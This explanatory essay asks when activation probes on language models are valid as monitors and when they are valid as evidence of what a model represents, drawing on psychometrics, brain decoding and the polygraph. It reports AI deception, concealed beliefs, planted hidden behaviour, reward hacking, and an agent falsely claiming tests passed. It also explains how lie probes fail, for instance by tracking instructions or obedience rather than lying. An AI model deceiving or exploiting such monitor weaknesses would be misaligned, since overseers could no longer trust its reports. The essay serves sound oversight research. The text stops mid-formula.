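# Monitoring and understanding: two standards of validity for probes of AI model internals

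## What a probe is and the two jobs it is given

A probe is a small classifier that takes an AI model's internal activity as input and predicts a label, such as whether a comment is toxic or whether an answer is a lie. Training the probe does not change the model. Researchers first built probes to study what neural networks compute, and many still do. More recently, AI companies have begun to run them on live traffic to detect misuse and misbehaviour with little compute. The same few lines of code can serve both jobs, so it is easy to mistake success at one for success at the other.

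### From text to activations

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind today's chat assistants, each layer adds its output to the list it receives, entry by entry. After layer 20, the list equals the starting list plus everything the first 20 layers contributed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, describes this running total, the "residual stream", as the channel through which the model's components exchange information. The list at one layer, for one piece of text, is an activation. In a large model it has thousands of entries, and one entry often responds to several unrelated things, so a probe takes all the entries as input.

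To train a probe, a researcher gathers texts, labels them, runs the model over them and stores the activations at a chosen layer. This takes little work. *Undercurrent* (2026), which presents software for running probes while a model generates text, includes an example using toxic and harmless comments. Each run took about four minutes on a laptop processor, and nearly all of that time was spent collecting activations.

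A model produces one activation per token, so the trainer also has to decide which tokens' activations to use. Some probes read only the last token of a text, and others average over the whole reply. In *Did you lie?*, a UK AI Security Institute study of lie detectors, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) instead asked the model whether it had lied in its last message, and trained a probe on the activation at its yes-or-no answer.

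### Fitting the probe

A linear probe computes a score

*s* = *w*·*h* + *b*

where *h* is the activation, *w* is a list of weights of the same length, and *b* is a constant. The product *w*·*h* means: multiply each entry of *h* by its weight and add up the results. Geometrically, *w* picks out a direction in the space of activations, and the score says how far along that direction a given activation lies. A monitor also needs a threshold, and flags every text that scores above it. Many probes first squeeze the score into the range from 0 to 1, which leaves the order of the texts unchanged. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe in *Undercurrent* gave a friendly remark about a recipe 0.025 and let the model carry on, while an insult scored 0.991 and stopped the reply after one token.

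There are two common ways to find *w*. Logistic regression adjusts the weights to reduce a penalty on wrong predictions, which grows steeply when the probe assigns a high probability to the wrong label. The difference of means sets *w* to the mean activation of the positive examples minus the mean activation of the negative ones. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, fitted both kinds of probe on the same activations. The two methods can give different weights. Suppose activations have only two entries, which average (1, 1) for lies and (0, 0) for honest answers, and that within each class the second entry varies by 5 either way while the first barely varies. Logistic regression will put nearly all its weight on the first entry. The difference of means gives *w* = (1, 1), which weights both entries equally, because averages don't reflect spread. But the difference of means has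 nothing to tune and works with very few examples, whereas logistic regression with thousands of weights can fit chance patterns in a small training set.

Some probes compute more than a weighted sum. An MLP probe passes the activation through a small neural network before scoring it. An attention probe learns which tokens to weight most heavily when it combines a whole text into one score. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) compares several designs of both kinds. The extra power of these probes makes their success harder to interpret.

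### Measuring accuracy

Here are six answers that a probe has scored, with invented numbers.

| Answer | True label | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | lie | 3.0 |
| B | lie | 1.5 |
| C | honest | 0.5 |
| D | lie | −0.5 |
| E | honest | −1.0 |
| F | honest | −2.5 |

With the threshold at 0, the probe flags A, B and C. Its recall, the share of true cases that it flags, is 2/3, and its false positive rate, the share of harmless cases that it flags, is 1/3. If the threshold is raised to 1, the probe no longer flags C but still flags A and B, which score above 1. If the threshold is lowered to −0.75, the probe also flags D, the lie it had missed, but it flags C again.

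AUROC needs no threshold. It is the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. The table gives nine pairs of a lie and an honest answer. The lie scores higher in all but one (D against C), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

A probe with a good AUROC can still be a bad alarm. Suppose a new kind of text raises every score by 2.5. The six answers stay in the same order, so the AUROC stays the same. But with the threshold still at 1, the probe flags two of the three honest answers along with all the lies.

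Researchers compute these figures on examples held out of training. A label's decodability is how well a probe can predict it on such examples, and researchers usually measure it with AUROC. The toxicity probe in *Undercurrent* reached an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.85, so the recipe and the insult were easy cases for it.

### Two sentences about one deception probe

In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published a linear probe for deception that several teams have since rebuilt. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), for example, reproduces it with logistic regression at layer 22 of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Each training example consists of an instruction to be honest or deceptive, followed by a plain factual statement that is cut short. The statements are the same under both instructions, so the label "deceptive" records which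 instruction preceded the statement, and no example has to contain a lie. To score a new reply, Cooney and colleagues average over its tokens, and they set the threshold so that the probe flags 1% of replies to a collection of ordinary requests.

"This probe *flags lies*" is a monitoring claim. It means that the probe's score picks out the target cases well enough for some stated use. Researchers can test the claim by counting the probe's hits and errors, though the counts can be wrong. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported a recall of at least 96% at a false positive rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues repeated the work and found a discrepancy in the released code for setting the threshold. After they corrected it, recall was 73.2%. They then built harder tests. AUROC was 0.91 on models prompted to lie about trivia and 0.75 on models they had trained to conceal something, such as a belief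 about the user's gender. Balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of harmless cases not flagged, fell further, from a median of 0.85 to 0.52, where 0.5 is guessing. On the trained models, the scores still tended to rank target cases above harmless ones, but the threshold barely separated them, much as with the shifted scores above.

The same person might write that *the model represents that it is lying*. This claim is stronger, but ambiguous. It could be a tracking claim, meaning that the probe's score follows lying itself and not something that accompanies lying. Or it could be a use claim, meaning that the model's own computation depends on what the probe reads.

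No decodability score can establish the tracking claim, as Klein shows with a short argument. Let *T* be 1 for a lie and 0 for an honest answer, and let *N* be 1 when a nuisance attribute is present and 0 when it is absent. A nuisance attribute is one other than lying that may accompany lying in the data. Suppose one probe outputs *T* and another outputs *T* + 0.5*N*. The second probe scores every lie 1 or 1.5 and every honest answer 0 or 0.5, so both probes rank every lie above every honest answer and have an AUROC of 1. But the second probe's score changes whenever *N* changes, even if *T* does not.

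Something similar seems to have happened to the deception probe. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play characters such as a flat-earther, and compared its false answers in character with its true answers as an ordinary assistant. A version of the probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.862. But the prompt alone was enough to tell them apart, since every false answer followed a character prompt and no true answer did. When both sets of answers followed the same character prompt, AUROC dropped to 0.438, slightly worse than guessing.

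What a model says while playing a role is arguably not a lie, but von Klinski and colleagues count it as one by stipulation, because it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant and can mislead users just the same. Their other tests do not depend on role-play. In one, the model gets a sum and a formatting instruction; the correct answer breaks the instruction and the wrong answer obeys it. The probe ranked correct answers above wrong ones only 17% of the time, which fits a score that tracks obedience better than one that tracks truth.

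The use claim needs a different kind of evidence. An activation can contain information that later layers never use, which Barez and colleagues describe as left over from earlier processing, and a probe will still detect it. To find out whether the model relies on that information, researchers have to intervene by changing the activation and observing the model's behaviour. Neither the use claim nor the tracking claim implies the other. A probe's score could track lying accurately even if the model does nothing with the information the probe reads. The model could also depend heavily on a direction that someone has labelled "lying" but that actually represents obedience.

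Cooney and colleagues make a similar distinction between two hopes for lie detectors. Their "weak hope" is that a detector helps in an audit alongside other tools, which it could do even if it picked up general misbehaviour that tends to go with lying rather than lying itself. Their "strong hope" is that a detector supports confident statements about what a model believes, for example that there is at least a 95% chance the model does not believe it has a certain goal. They judge the strong hope well out of reach for current methods and the weak hope still plausible.

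### The precedent in brain imaging

Neuroscientists ran into this problem before AI researchers did. The 2006 Pittsburgh Brain Activity Interpretation Competition challenged entrants to predict from brain scans how people had perceived the objects, sounds and emotions in segments of a film. *Deconstructing multivariate decoding for the study of brain function* (Hebart and Baker, 2017) reports that the winners were data scientists who acknowledged that they had not known much about the brain. Many of the points their classifier relied on were in the brain's fluid-filled ventricles and in other regions that mostly carry physiological noise. The best predictors may have been traces of head movement. In 2007 the competition had a separate prize for contributions to understanding brain function.

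Hebart and Baker therefore distinguish decoding for prediction from decoding for interpretation. In prediction, accuracy is the goal and the source of the signal hardly matters. They hold that a predictive model should even use a non-neural source if it is present in every relevant dataset. In interpretation, accuracy need only be reliably better than chance, but the source matters much more. Head movement would invalidate an interpretation even if it accompanied the experimental condition every time. They add in a footnote that information in a brain region need not reach any other region or play a part in behaviour, which is why a tracking claim does not establish a use claim.

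The parallel with language models is close but not exact. A scanner picks up movement and pulse along with neural activity, while an activation contains only what the model computed. The counterpart of head movement is an attribute of the text, such as an instruction to deceive, that the model processes and that happens to correlate with the label in the training data. A monitor can rely on such an attribute as long as the cases it has to catch continue to have it.

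### From research tool to working monitor

Researchers first used probes for interpretation. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. In ResNet-50, one of the image classifiers they studied, the probe's error fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last layer they list. Later layers cannot contain more information about the picture than the picture itself, so the falling error means that the network had rearranged the information into a form that a weighted sum can pick out. Over the next few years, according to Barez and colleagues, language researchers decoded many properties from activations, including syntactic categories and sentence length.

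Researchers turned to probes for monitoring once there were language models that people had reason to distrust. In 2024 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied a model with a planted hidden behaviour. They built a difference-of-means probe from contrasting prompts, such as a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous, answered once with yes and once with no. The probe detected the hidden behaviour with an AUROC above 99%. Barez and colleagues accept this as a proper use of probing because the aim was detection. A year later Anthropic tested linear probes as a way to screen for harmful content with less computation, because the probe reuses activations the model has already computed.

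By 2026, AI companies were using probes in working systems. Kramár and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, found that their best probes performed about as well as language models doing the same screening, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Their findings informed the probes that now screen for cyberattack requests in Gemini. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a linear probe that screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. Over a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the whole system refused 0.05% of harmless queries. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) lists activation probes as "Layer 0" of the company's internal monitoring, ahead of a model-based reviewer and an investigative agent.

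Researchers still pursue the older aim of understanding models, and a title sometimes claims both understanding and monitoring. In September, the interpretability company Goodfire published a study of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating on a task, under the title *Models know when they're reward hacking — and we can catch them at scale*. "We can catch them" is a claim about monitoring, while "Models know" is a claim about understanding. The claim about understanding is stronger than the summary under the title, which describes an internal signal that "accompanies" reward hacking.

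## How psychological testing separates accuracy from meaning

Psychologists faced the gap between "we can catch them" and "models know" long before language models existed. A psychological test, like a probe, produces a number, and the number may predict something useful even if nobody knows what it measures. Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to specify what test developers should investigate before they publish a test. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl, separated validation against a criterion from what they called construct validity, a distinction that later theorists have built on or attacked.

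### Tests built to match a criterion

A criterion is an independent record of the thing a tester wants to predict, such as job performance or a psychiatric diagnosis. The tester gives people the test, obtains the criterion for the same people and computes the correlation between the two, a number between −1 and 1 that is near 0 when higher test scores do not tend to go with either higher or lower values of the criterion. The content of the test need not matter. Cronbach and Meehl remark that an employer does not care whether applicants can manipulate blocks, but scores on a block test may predict something the employer does care about.

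The Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory is a questionnaire for assessing personality and mental disorder. Its original developers chose items because groups of patients answered them differently from people who were not patients. They based one scale, Pd (for "psychopathic deviate"), on the answers of hospital patients diagnosed with psychopathic personality. Training a linear probe is much the same. In both cases, nobody has to explain how the inputs (answers or activations) relate to the label.

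Later studies gave the Pd scale to other groups. Minnesota hunters who had carelessly shot someone scored higher than other hunters. High-school students whose classmates judged them least responsible scored more than a standard deviation above those judged most responsible. Professional actors also scored high. A hospital using the scale to find psychopathic patients would probably get false alarms from actors, but their scores give a psychologist evidence about what the scale measures, because the diagnosis alone gives no reason to expect actors and careless hunters to resemble each other.

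Cronbach and Meehl say that any clinician who knew the inventory would have guessed these results from a rough idea of what a psychopathic deviate is like. They claim only slight support from the hunters' scores, and they are right to be cautious, because an idea loose enough to cover actors, careless hunters and nurses who are unafraid of mental patients rules out little.

### Tests that claim to measure something

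Construct validity becomes an issue once a test's developer says what a score means. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test X that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. The developer can report that correlation and describe the experiment without interpreting what X measures. If the developer says that X measures proneness to anxiety, however, that interpretation could be wrong. X might instead measure academic ambition, and ambitious students might sweat more when they hear that they have failed.

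To decide between the two readings, the developer has to work out what else each predicts. If X measures anxiety, its scores should correlate with other students' ratings of tenseness and with an established anxiety questionnaire. If X measures ambition, they should correlate with students' career aims. In the example, the scores correlate 0.45 with the tenseness ratings, 0.68 with the questionnaire and negligibly with career aims, so anxiety is the better reading.

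The construct is the attribute behind the scores, here proneness to anxiety. Cronbach and Meehl call the predicted relations around it a nomological network, or network of laws, and hold that this network gives the construct its meaning. So people with different networks can't agree on whether a test is valid. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" for open attacks only, and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence may convince the second that a test measures aggressiveness and the first that it doesn't. People can disagree about the word "lie" in the same way. A deception probe that misses false statements made in character has made a mistake only if those statements are lies, as von Klinski and colleagues stipulate they are.

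A failed prediction therefore has three possible explanations: the test does not measure the construct, the theory behind the prediction is wrong, or the experiment was flawed. Researchers may keep the test and revise the theory, but Cronbach and Meehl then require them to test the revision on fresh data, because otherwise they could adjust the theory to fit each failure.

The criterion can also be wrong. Suppose a psychologist checks a test of "compulsive rigidity" against a psychiatrist's ratings. One patient seems easygoing, but he straightens a desk blotter, which inclines the psychiatrist to rate him rigid. If the test disagrees with the rating, it's hard to say which is wrong. People can even come to trust a test more than its criterion. They first judged temperature by touch, and found the thermometer credible because it roughly agreed with them. It then proved more consistent than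 touch, and physicists explained why mercury expands with heat. People now trust the thermometer when the two disagree.

Close agreement with a rough criterion can be a bad sign. Scores on an intelligence item should rise with age among schoolchildren, but Cronbach and Meehl would suspect an item that correlated 0.95 with age, because children of the same age differ in intelligence. Similarly, a deception probe that reproduced its training labels perfectly might well have learned to detect the instruction to deceive rather than deception itself.

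Cronbach and Meehl's paper also shows how to put rough limits on construct validity. The square of a correlation is the share of variation that two measures have in common. If a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, and creativity by definition has nothing to do with knowledge, then at least 16% of the creativity test's reliable variation is irrelevant. If the creativity test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that calls for some creativity, a tentative lower limit for the relevant share is 36%. The relevant share then lies between 36% and 84%. According to Schimmack's *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, few psychologists make estimates like these, so the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown.

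### Agreement and distinctness

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned part of this programme into a procedure. They start from the idea that every test score reflects both an attribute and the method used to measure it. Scores on an anxiety questionnaire, for example, depend on anxiety but also on how people fill in questionnaires, such as a tendency to choose extreme answers. Two questionnaires may therefore agree because they share a method. To separate the two influences, a researcher measures at least two attributes by at least two methods and examines all the correlations together. The small matrix below uses invented numbers.

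| | Anxiety, questionnaire | Ambition, questionnaire | Anxiety, friends' ratings | Ambition, friends' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety, questionnaire | – | | | |
| Ambition, questionnaire | 0.40 | – | | |
| Anxiety, friends' ratings | **0.55** | 0.20 | – | |
| Ambition, friends' ratings | 0.15 | **0.50** | 0.35 | – |

The bold figures are correlations between two measures of the same attribute by different methods. Convergent evidence requires them to be well above zero. Discriminant evidence requires them to be higher than the correlations between measures that share neither attribute nor method (0.15 and 0.20), and higher than those between different attributes measured by the same method (0.40 and 0.35). The attributes should also relate to each other in the same pattern whatever the method, but checking this requires at least three attributes.

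The matrix passes because sharing a method raises the correlation between anxiety and ambition only from 0.15 or 0.20 to 0.35 or 0.40, which is still below the bold correlations between different measures of the same attribute. If the two questionnaire scores correlated at 0.70 instead of 0.40, a person's anxiety score would predict their ambition score on the same kind of form better than it would predict how anxious their friends find them. The bold figures would not have changed, so a researcher who looked only for agreement between methods would miss the problem.

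Most of the real matrices that Campbell and Fiske collected did badly. In a study of laboratory animals, activity-wheel measures of hunger and thirst correlated 0.87, about as closely as each measure agreed with itself on repetition (0.83 and 0.92), so both apparently reflected something about activity in the wheel. Three parts of a "social intelligence" test correlated between 0.23 and 0.31 with one another and between 0.29 and 0.48 with parts of an ordinary test of mental alertness, which gives no sign of a separate social intelligence.

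The format of a probe's training texts is part of its method. Two lie probes trained on the same kind of prompt may agree because both respond to the prompt rather than to lying. Their agreement is more informative if one learned from role-play and the other from a different format, such as sales conversations.

### From types of validity to arguments

By the 1990s some theorists thought that the division into types had done harm. In 1995 Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, called it fragmented and incomplete, because it treats the types as substitutes for one another and leaves out the consequences of using a test. Messick defines validity as an overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support the interpretations and actions that people base on scores. The judgement has six aspects, which a mathematics exam can illustrate:

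- Content: the questions cover the important parts of the subject.
- Substantive: pupils solve the problems by the reasoning that the exam is about. Researchers can check this by asking some of them to think aloud.
- Structural: the rule for adding up points fits the way the skills combine.
- Generalisability: scores keep their meaning across tasks, groups of pupils, occasions and markers.
- External: scores correlate with other measures as theory predicts. Convergent, discriminant and criterion evidence all belong under this heading.
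- Consequential: the effects of interpreting and using the scores, especially unfair effects that come from flaws in the exam.

Messick also describes two general threats to validity. A mathematics exam that covers only algebra measures too little of the subject, which he calls construct underrepresentation. An exam with long-winded questions that poor readers struggle to follow also measures reading ability, which he calls construct-irrelevant variance. But he adds a qualification that is important for probes. If the only aim is to predict success in work that requires both reading and mathematics, the effect of reading ability on the score is relevant to what the score is meant to predict. It makes the score a worse measure of mathematical ability but possibly a better predictor of success. Hebart and Baker made much the same point about head movement in brain scans.

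To show how interpretation, use, evidence and consequences fit together, Messick arranges them in a table:

| | Interpreting the score | Using the score |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Construct validity | Construct validity, plus relevance to the purpose and benefits relative to costs |
| Consequences | Construct validity, plus the values implied by the interpretation | All of these, plus the social consequences of use |

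The values in the lower left cell may come from the name given to a score. Labeling a score "deception" rather than, say, "departure from the assistant's usual answers" already suggests wrongdoing. Theorists dispute whether validity should include consequences at all, and Messick himself rejects "consequential validity" as a separate type. More important for monitoring, construct validity appears in all four cells. On this view, even a purely practical use depends on some account of what the score means.

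Michael Kane proposed a more selective approach in 1992. As Messick describes it, the tester sets out the argument that leads from a score to a proposed interpretation and use, then looks for evidence where the argument most needs it. Kane's example is a test that sends students either to remedial algebra or to calculus, and he examines seven assumptions behind it. Using a test this way assumes, for instance, that it covers the algebra that calculus depends on and that the remedial course helps the students who take it.

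Messick worries that the argument may leave something out. Kane's argument does not address whether a single total is the right kind of score. With a total, a student can make up for failing at one skill by doing well at others, even if calculus requires that skill. Messick's six aspects of validity are meant to catch such omissions.

A probe used as a monitor needs a fairly short validity argument of the kind Kane describes. Suppose the claim is that, in traffic like last month's, scores above a threshold pick out most of the replies that careful reviewers would call deceptive. The argument requires reliable reviewers, a representative sample and a stable threshold, but not an account of what the probe reads. The claim that "the model represents that it is lying" needs a much longer argument, because anyone making it has to address every plausible rival explanation, such as obedience or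 role-play.

### Whether validity belongs to the test

Cronbach and Meehl wrote that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences," and Messick and Kane kept to that view. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) rejected it in *The Concept of Validity*. They define a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. This makes validity a fact about the test, regardless of what evidence anyone has for it.

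Even a strong correlation is not enough to meet this definition. The number of open umbrellas in a street predicts very well whether the pavement is wet, but it does not measure wetness. Rain causes both, so drying the pavement would not close the umbrellas.

The definition captures what most people mean when they say that a test measures something. But it offers no procedure for finding out whether the attribute exists, so researchers still need the kinds of evidence that Cronbach, Meehl, Campbell and Fiske described. It is also more lenient than it looks. Klein's second probe, whose score mixes lying with a nuisance, satisfies it as long as lying causes part of the score, but the tracking claim requires more. Borsboom and colleagues ask whether the attribute affects the score, while the use claim concerns a different causal step, whether the activation affects what the model does next.

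For Messick and Kane, monitoring and understanding share one standard, which is whether the evidence supports the inference that someone wants to draw. The same probe can meet that standard for one claim and fail it for another. They would probably differ over how much a monitor requires, because Messick wants some account of the score's meaning in every case, whereas Kane's method calls for one only if the argument relies on it. For Borsboom and colleagues, validity concerns only measurement, so users should judge a monitor that catches lies by detecting some attribute that accompanies lying as a predictor, not as a partly valid measure of lying.

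The two views of validity differ little in practice, since people on both sides deny that accuracy alone can show what a score means. For probes, treating validity as a property of inferences is the better working rule because it requires people to state their claim before they defend it. The causal definition is still useful for remembering that anyone who claims to measure lying inside a model assumes the model has some state that can properly be called lying.

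### The polygraph

The polygraph, or lie detector, has fair accuracy but very little theory behind it. A National Research Council committee reviewed the science while the US Department of Energy was using the test to screen employees of its weapons laboratories for espionage and sabotage. The committee's report, *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), distinguishes two kinds of validity. Criterion validity, which the committee also calls "accuracy", is how well the test's results match actual truthfulness. Construct validity is how well a theory explains why the test works.

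The usual theory of the polygraph is that lying produces psychological arousal, which in turn produces physical arousal. The polygraph records sweating, breathing, heart rate and blood pressure, and an examiner or a computer combines the recordings into a judgement. Each step has to hold, and the committee found weaknesses in several. The physical signs of arousal vary considerably from person to person, there is no good evidence that lying has the same psychological significance for everyone, and people become aroused for other reasons, including the fear of a false accusation.

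Examiners try to allow for individual differences by comparing each person's reactions to questions about the matter under investigation with their reactions to comparison questions. But an innocent weapons scientist may well react more strongly to "Have you committed espionage?" than to a question about whether they have ever taken someone else's property.

The National Research Council describes an experiment that separates lying from significance. Each participant chose a card from a set. Some then denied having chosen any of the cards, so they lied only about the chosen one. Others claimed to have chosen all of them, so they lied about every card except the chosen one. The chosen card produced a distinctive reaction in both groups. In this experiment, the reaction therefore depended on the card's significance to the person and not on whether the person was lying about it. In Campbell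 and Fiske's terms, this is discriminant evidence against interpreting the reaction as a measure of lying.

Some defenders of the polygraph accept that it detects significance, and appeal to the "orienting response" that people show to anything novel or personally important. The National Research Council committee replied that examiners do not act as if they believed this, because they go through the questions with the person beforehand, which should weaken an orienting response. Several other theories were in circulation, and some of them imply that truthful people will sometimes react as liars do. The committee found no serious attempt at construct validation.

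The polygraph's record on accuracy was better. Across 52 laboratory datasets covering 3,099 examinations, the National Research Council calculated a median accuracy index of 0.86, on the same scale as AUROC. Seven datasets from real investigations had a median of 0.89. But at a false positive rate of about 10%, the share of liars caught ranged from 43% to 100% across studies.

Both medians probably overstate the test's accuracy. Laboratory participants, often students lying about a mock crime, had little to lose and no training in how to beat the test. In real investigations, the examiner often knew something about the case beforehand, and researchers sometimes had to rely on a confession to determine the truth. The committee concluded that the polygraph separates lies from truth at rates "well above chance, though well below perfection" when untrained people are questioned about specific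 incidents.

The National Research Council treats accuracy as necessary but not sufficient for validity, because accuracy figures apply only to the kinds of people and settings studied. Spies and terrorists do not volunteer for studies, and they may have learned countermeasures that nobody has tested. The council compares the polygraph with airport X-ray machines. Engineers know how different materials show up in an X-ray image, so they have some reason to expect the machine to reveal a weapon hidden in a new way. Polygraph examiners have no comparable knowledge, and more testing can't entirely make up for that lack, because no one can test every kind of person and every countermeasure.

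The criterion for screening was also unclear. Of the first 2,000 employees tested under the Energy Department's programme, 85 showed significant responses, and officials cleared all 85 after the employees admitted minor lapses. If the aim was to find serious breaches, these results were false positives. Some examiners seemed to count them as successes, which would mean the test was meant to detect any lapse at all. In that case, many of the employees who passed may have been false negatives, because officials also told the committee that nearly everyone with a security clearance has committed some minor infraction.

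Confessions do not show that the polygraph detects lies accurately. An examinee who believes the machine works may confess to avoid being caught, and the National Research Council found no evidence that people confess more readily when tested with a real polygraph than with an inert machine they believe is real. The council treats the polygraph's usefulness in eliciting confessions as separate from its validity. It judged the polygraph too inaccurate for screening the laboratories' employees, partly because spies are so rare among them.

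The National Research Council nevertheless allows in its report that a suitable set of physical measures might prove accurate enough to be useful in certain settings, even without strong support for the underlying theory. This is compatible with the demand for construct validity, because the committee wants theory mainly as a guide to untested cases. Users therefore need more theory the further they apply a test beyond the cases on which it has been checked.

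### The same questions for a probe

Most of these ideas apply directly to probes, but the use claim is an exception. Psychologists ask what produces a score, and the answers on a form play no part in the person's later thinking. But the activation that a probe reads is a step in the model's computation, so researchers can also ask what the model does with it. The closest idea in testing theory is Messick's substantive aspect, which concerns the process behind a response. The table below uses lying as the example target.

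| Idea from testing | Question about a probe |
|---|---|
| Criterion validity | On cases like those it will meet in use, how well do its flags match an independent record of lying? |
| A fallible criterion | Where did the labels come from, and might they record something else, such as an instruction? |
| Construct validity | How well do theory and evidence support reading the score as a measure of lying? |
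| Nomological network | If the score follows lying, what else should raise or lower it, and does it? |
| Convergent evidence | Does the score agree with ways of detecting lies that rely on different data and methods? |
| Discriminant evidence | Does the score stay the same when obedience or role-play changes and lying does not? |
| Construct underrepresentation | Does the probe miss whole kinds of lie, such as those that no prompt asked for? |
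| Construct-irrelevant variance | How much of the variation in the score comes from something other than lying? |
| Substantive aspect | What process in the model produces the activations that the probe scores as lies? |
| Validation as argument (Kane) | What has to be true for the score to justify this claim or action, and which step has the least support? |
| Causal definition (Borsboom and colleagues) | Does the model have a state that counts as lying, and do changes in that state change the score? |
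| Consequential aspect | What happens after a flag, and does any of the harm come from a flaw in the probe? |

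## Testing whether a probe flags the right cases

A monitoring claim requires criterion validity, and establishing it is mostly careful counting. Evaluators have to define a true case before they can count false alarms, and they have to decide how serious a false alarm is before they can choose a threshold.

### The use, the criterion and the labels

Stating a probe's use means specifying which exchanges it will read and what will happen after it flags one. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, wanted to find exchanges, such as requests for medical advice, in which a model's output could lead to serious harm. A flag would send the exchange to another system for closer review, so they could tolerate many false alarms. Kramár and colleagues screen prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. A false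 alarm there may interrupt a programmer's legitimate work, and programmers send many prompts.

To obtain a criterion, the developer has to define a true case and decide how to recognise one. McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the stakes in each text from 1 to 10 and report its confidence in the rating. They trained their probes on activations from layer 31 of Llama 3.3 70B as it processed about 8,000 texts written by GPT-4o. They tested the probes on six outside datasets, including doctors' notes, social media posts about mental health and prompts that people had written to provoke harmful replies. They dropped texts with middling or low-confidence ratings, and balanced each dataset so that half the texts were high-stakes. Both steps make the results easier to interpret, but real traffic includes borderline cases and is not balanced.

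The team also labelled 20 texts from each dataset by hand, with two people judging each text. The human labels matched GPT-4o's 87% of the time and each other 78% of the time. On one dataset, where the right answer often depends on cultural knowledge, the figures fell to 75% and 58%. Testing a probe against labels like these cannot show that the probe is more accurate than the labels.

The labels have to be independent of the probe. GPT-4o assigned them without seeing the probe's scores, but it also labelled the training texts, and McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that their probe may have learned GPT-4o's idea of high stakes rather than a broader one. Labels are even less independent when reviewers read only the exchanges that a probe has flagged. Those reviewers can count the probe's false alarms but not the cases it missed.

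### Why deception is hard to label

For some targets, nobody yet has a reliable way to label examples. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that this is the main obstacle to detecting strategic deception, by which they mean a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. They examined examples from earlier studies and found reasons to doubt many of the labels.

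Some misleading behaviour is closer to a reflex than to a strategy. An opossum that plays dead fools predators without considering what they believe, and a model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice may be doing something similar. A harder case to classify is a model trained to summarise loan applications, which was rewarded for favouring certain nationalities but penalised for mentioning nationality in the summary. It learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured countries in more critical language, which avoided the penalty. It may have planned this or acquired a habit of harsher wording. To tell which, researchers have to vary the situation, for instance by changing what the model has reason to think its reader believes, and see whether its behaviour changes.

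Role-play can also make it unclear whether a model is being dishonest. One prompt in MASK, a benchmark for honesty, casts the model as a secret service agent whom the President asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that everything was secure, but it also described its own posture and facial expression, as if writing a scene in a novel. MASK counts the answer as dishonest because it contradicts a fact in the prompt. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who had most likely written such prompts, it often named an AI safety researcher.

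A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then found it very difficult to get Gemini to say otherwise. After the MASK prompts, by contrast, telling Gemini that it could stop role-playing almost always worked. The claim to be Qwen may therefore have been an honest mistake, but many datasets would label it a lie because it contradicts what the model said in another context.

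Reading the model's written reasoning can help to label test cases, since a written plan to mislead is strong evidence of deception. Smith and colleagues consider such labels sound for current models. But this method would label any deception that the model did not write out as honest. Every example labeled deceptive would also contain words about deceiving, so a probe that detected only those words would get a perfect score.

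The other proposed remedies have similar problems. Researchers can train a model to hold a particular belief and lie about it, but they still have to check that the model acquired the belief, and they can't do that by asking a model trained to conceal it. They can look for any statement the model knows to be false, whether or not it is meant to deceive, but they still need to know what the model believes. They can also study agents doing real tasks, whose actions may contradict their words, but the agents' behaviour has more possible explanations.

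Researchers can avoid much of this by giving a monitor a narrower target than deception, such as any report in which a coding agent says that the tests passed when the log shows that they failed. Anyone with the log can check that. Smith and colleagues likewise think that specifying observable behaviour in current models would give researchers a useful target that is much harder to fake, though it would differ from deception. Whoever publishes the monitor's recall should then describe it as recall for false test reports, not for deception.

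### Choosing the threshold

A threshold or layer chosen using the test data will seem better than it is, because the choice fits chance patterns in those data. *Why2Speak* (2026), which probes for a model's decision whether to intervene, therefore selects layers using the training data alone. Kramár and colleagues trained each of their probe designs 100 times from different random starting points, then kept the run with the lowest error on a separate validation set. Another run often did much better on the test set, but choosing it for that reason would have biased the result.

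They also used different kinds of ordinary harmless prompts in the validation and test sets. Those in the validation set were unrelated to coding, while those in the test set were all about coding. A threshold that works on both sets is more likely to work on a third kind of prompt.

To pick the threshold, they minimised a weighted average of error rates,

loss = (*w*₁*e*₁ + *w*₂*e*₂ + …) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + …)

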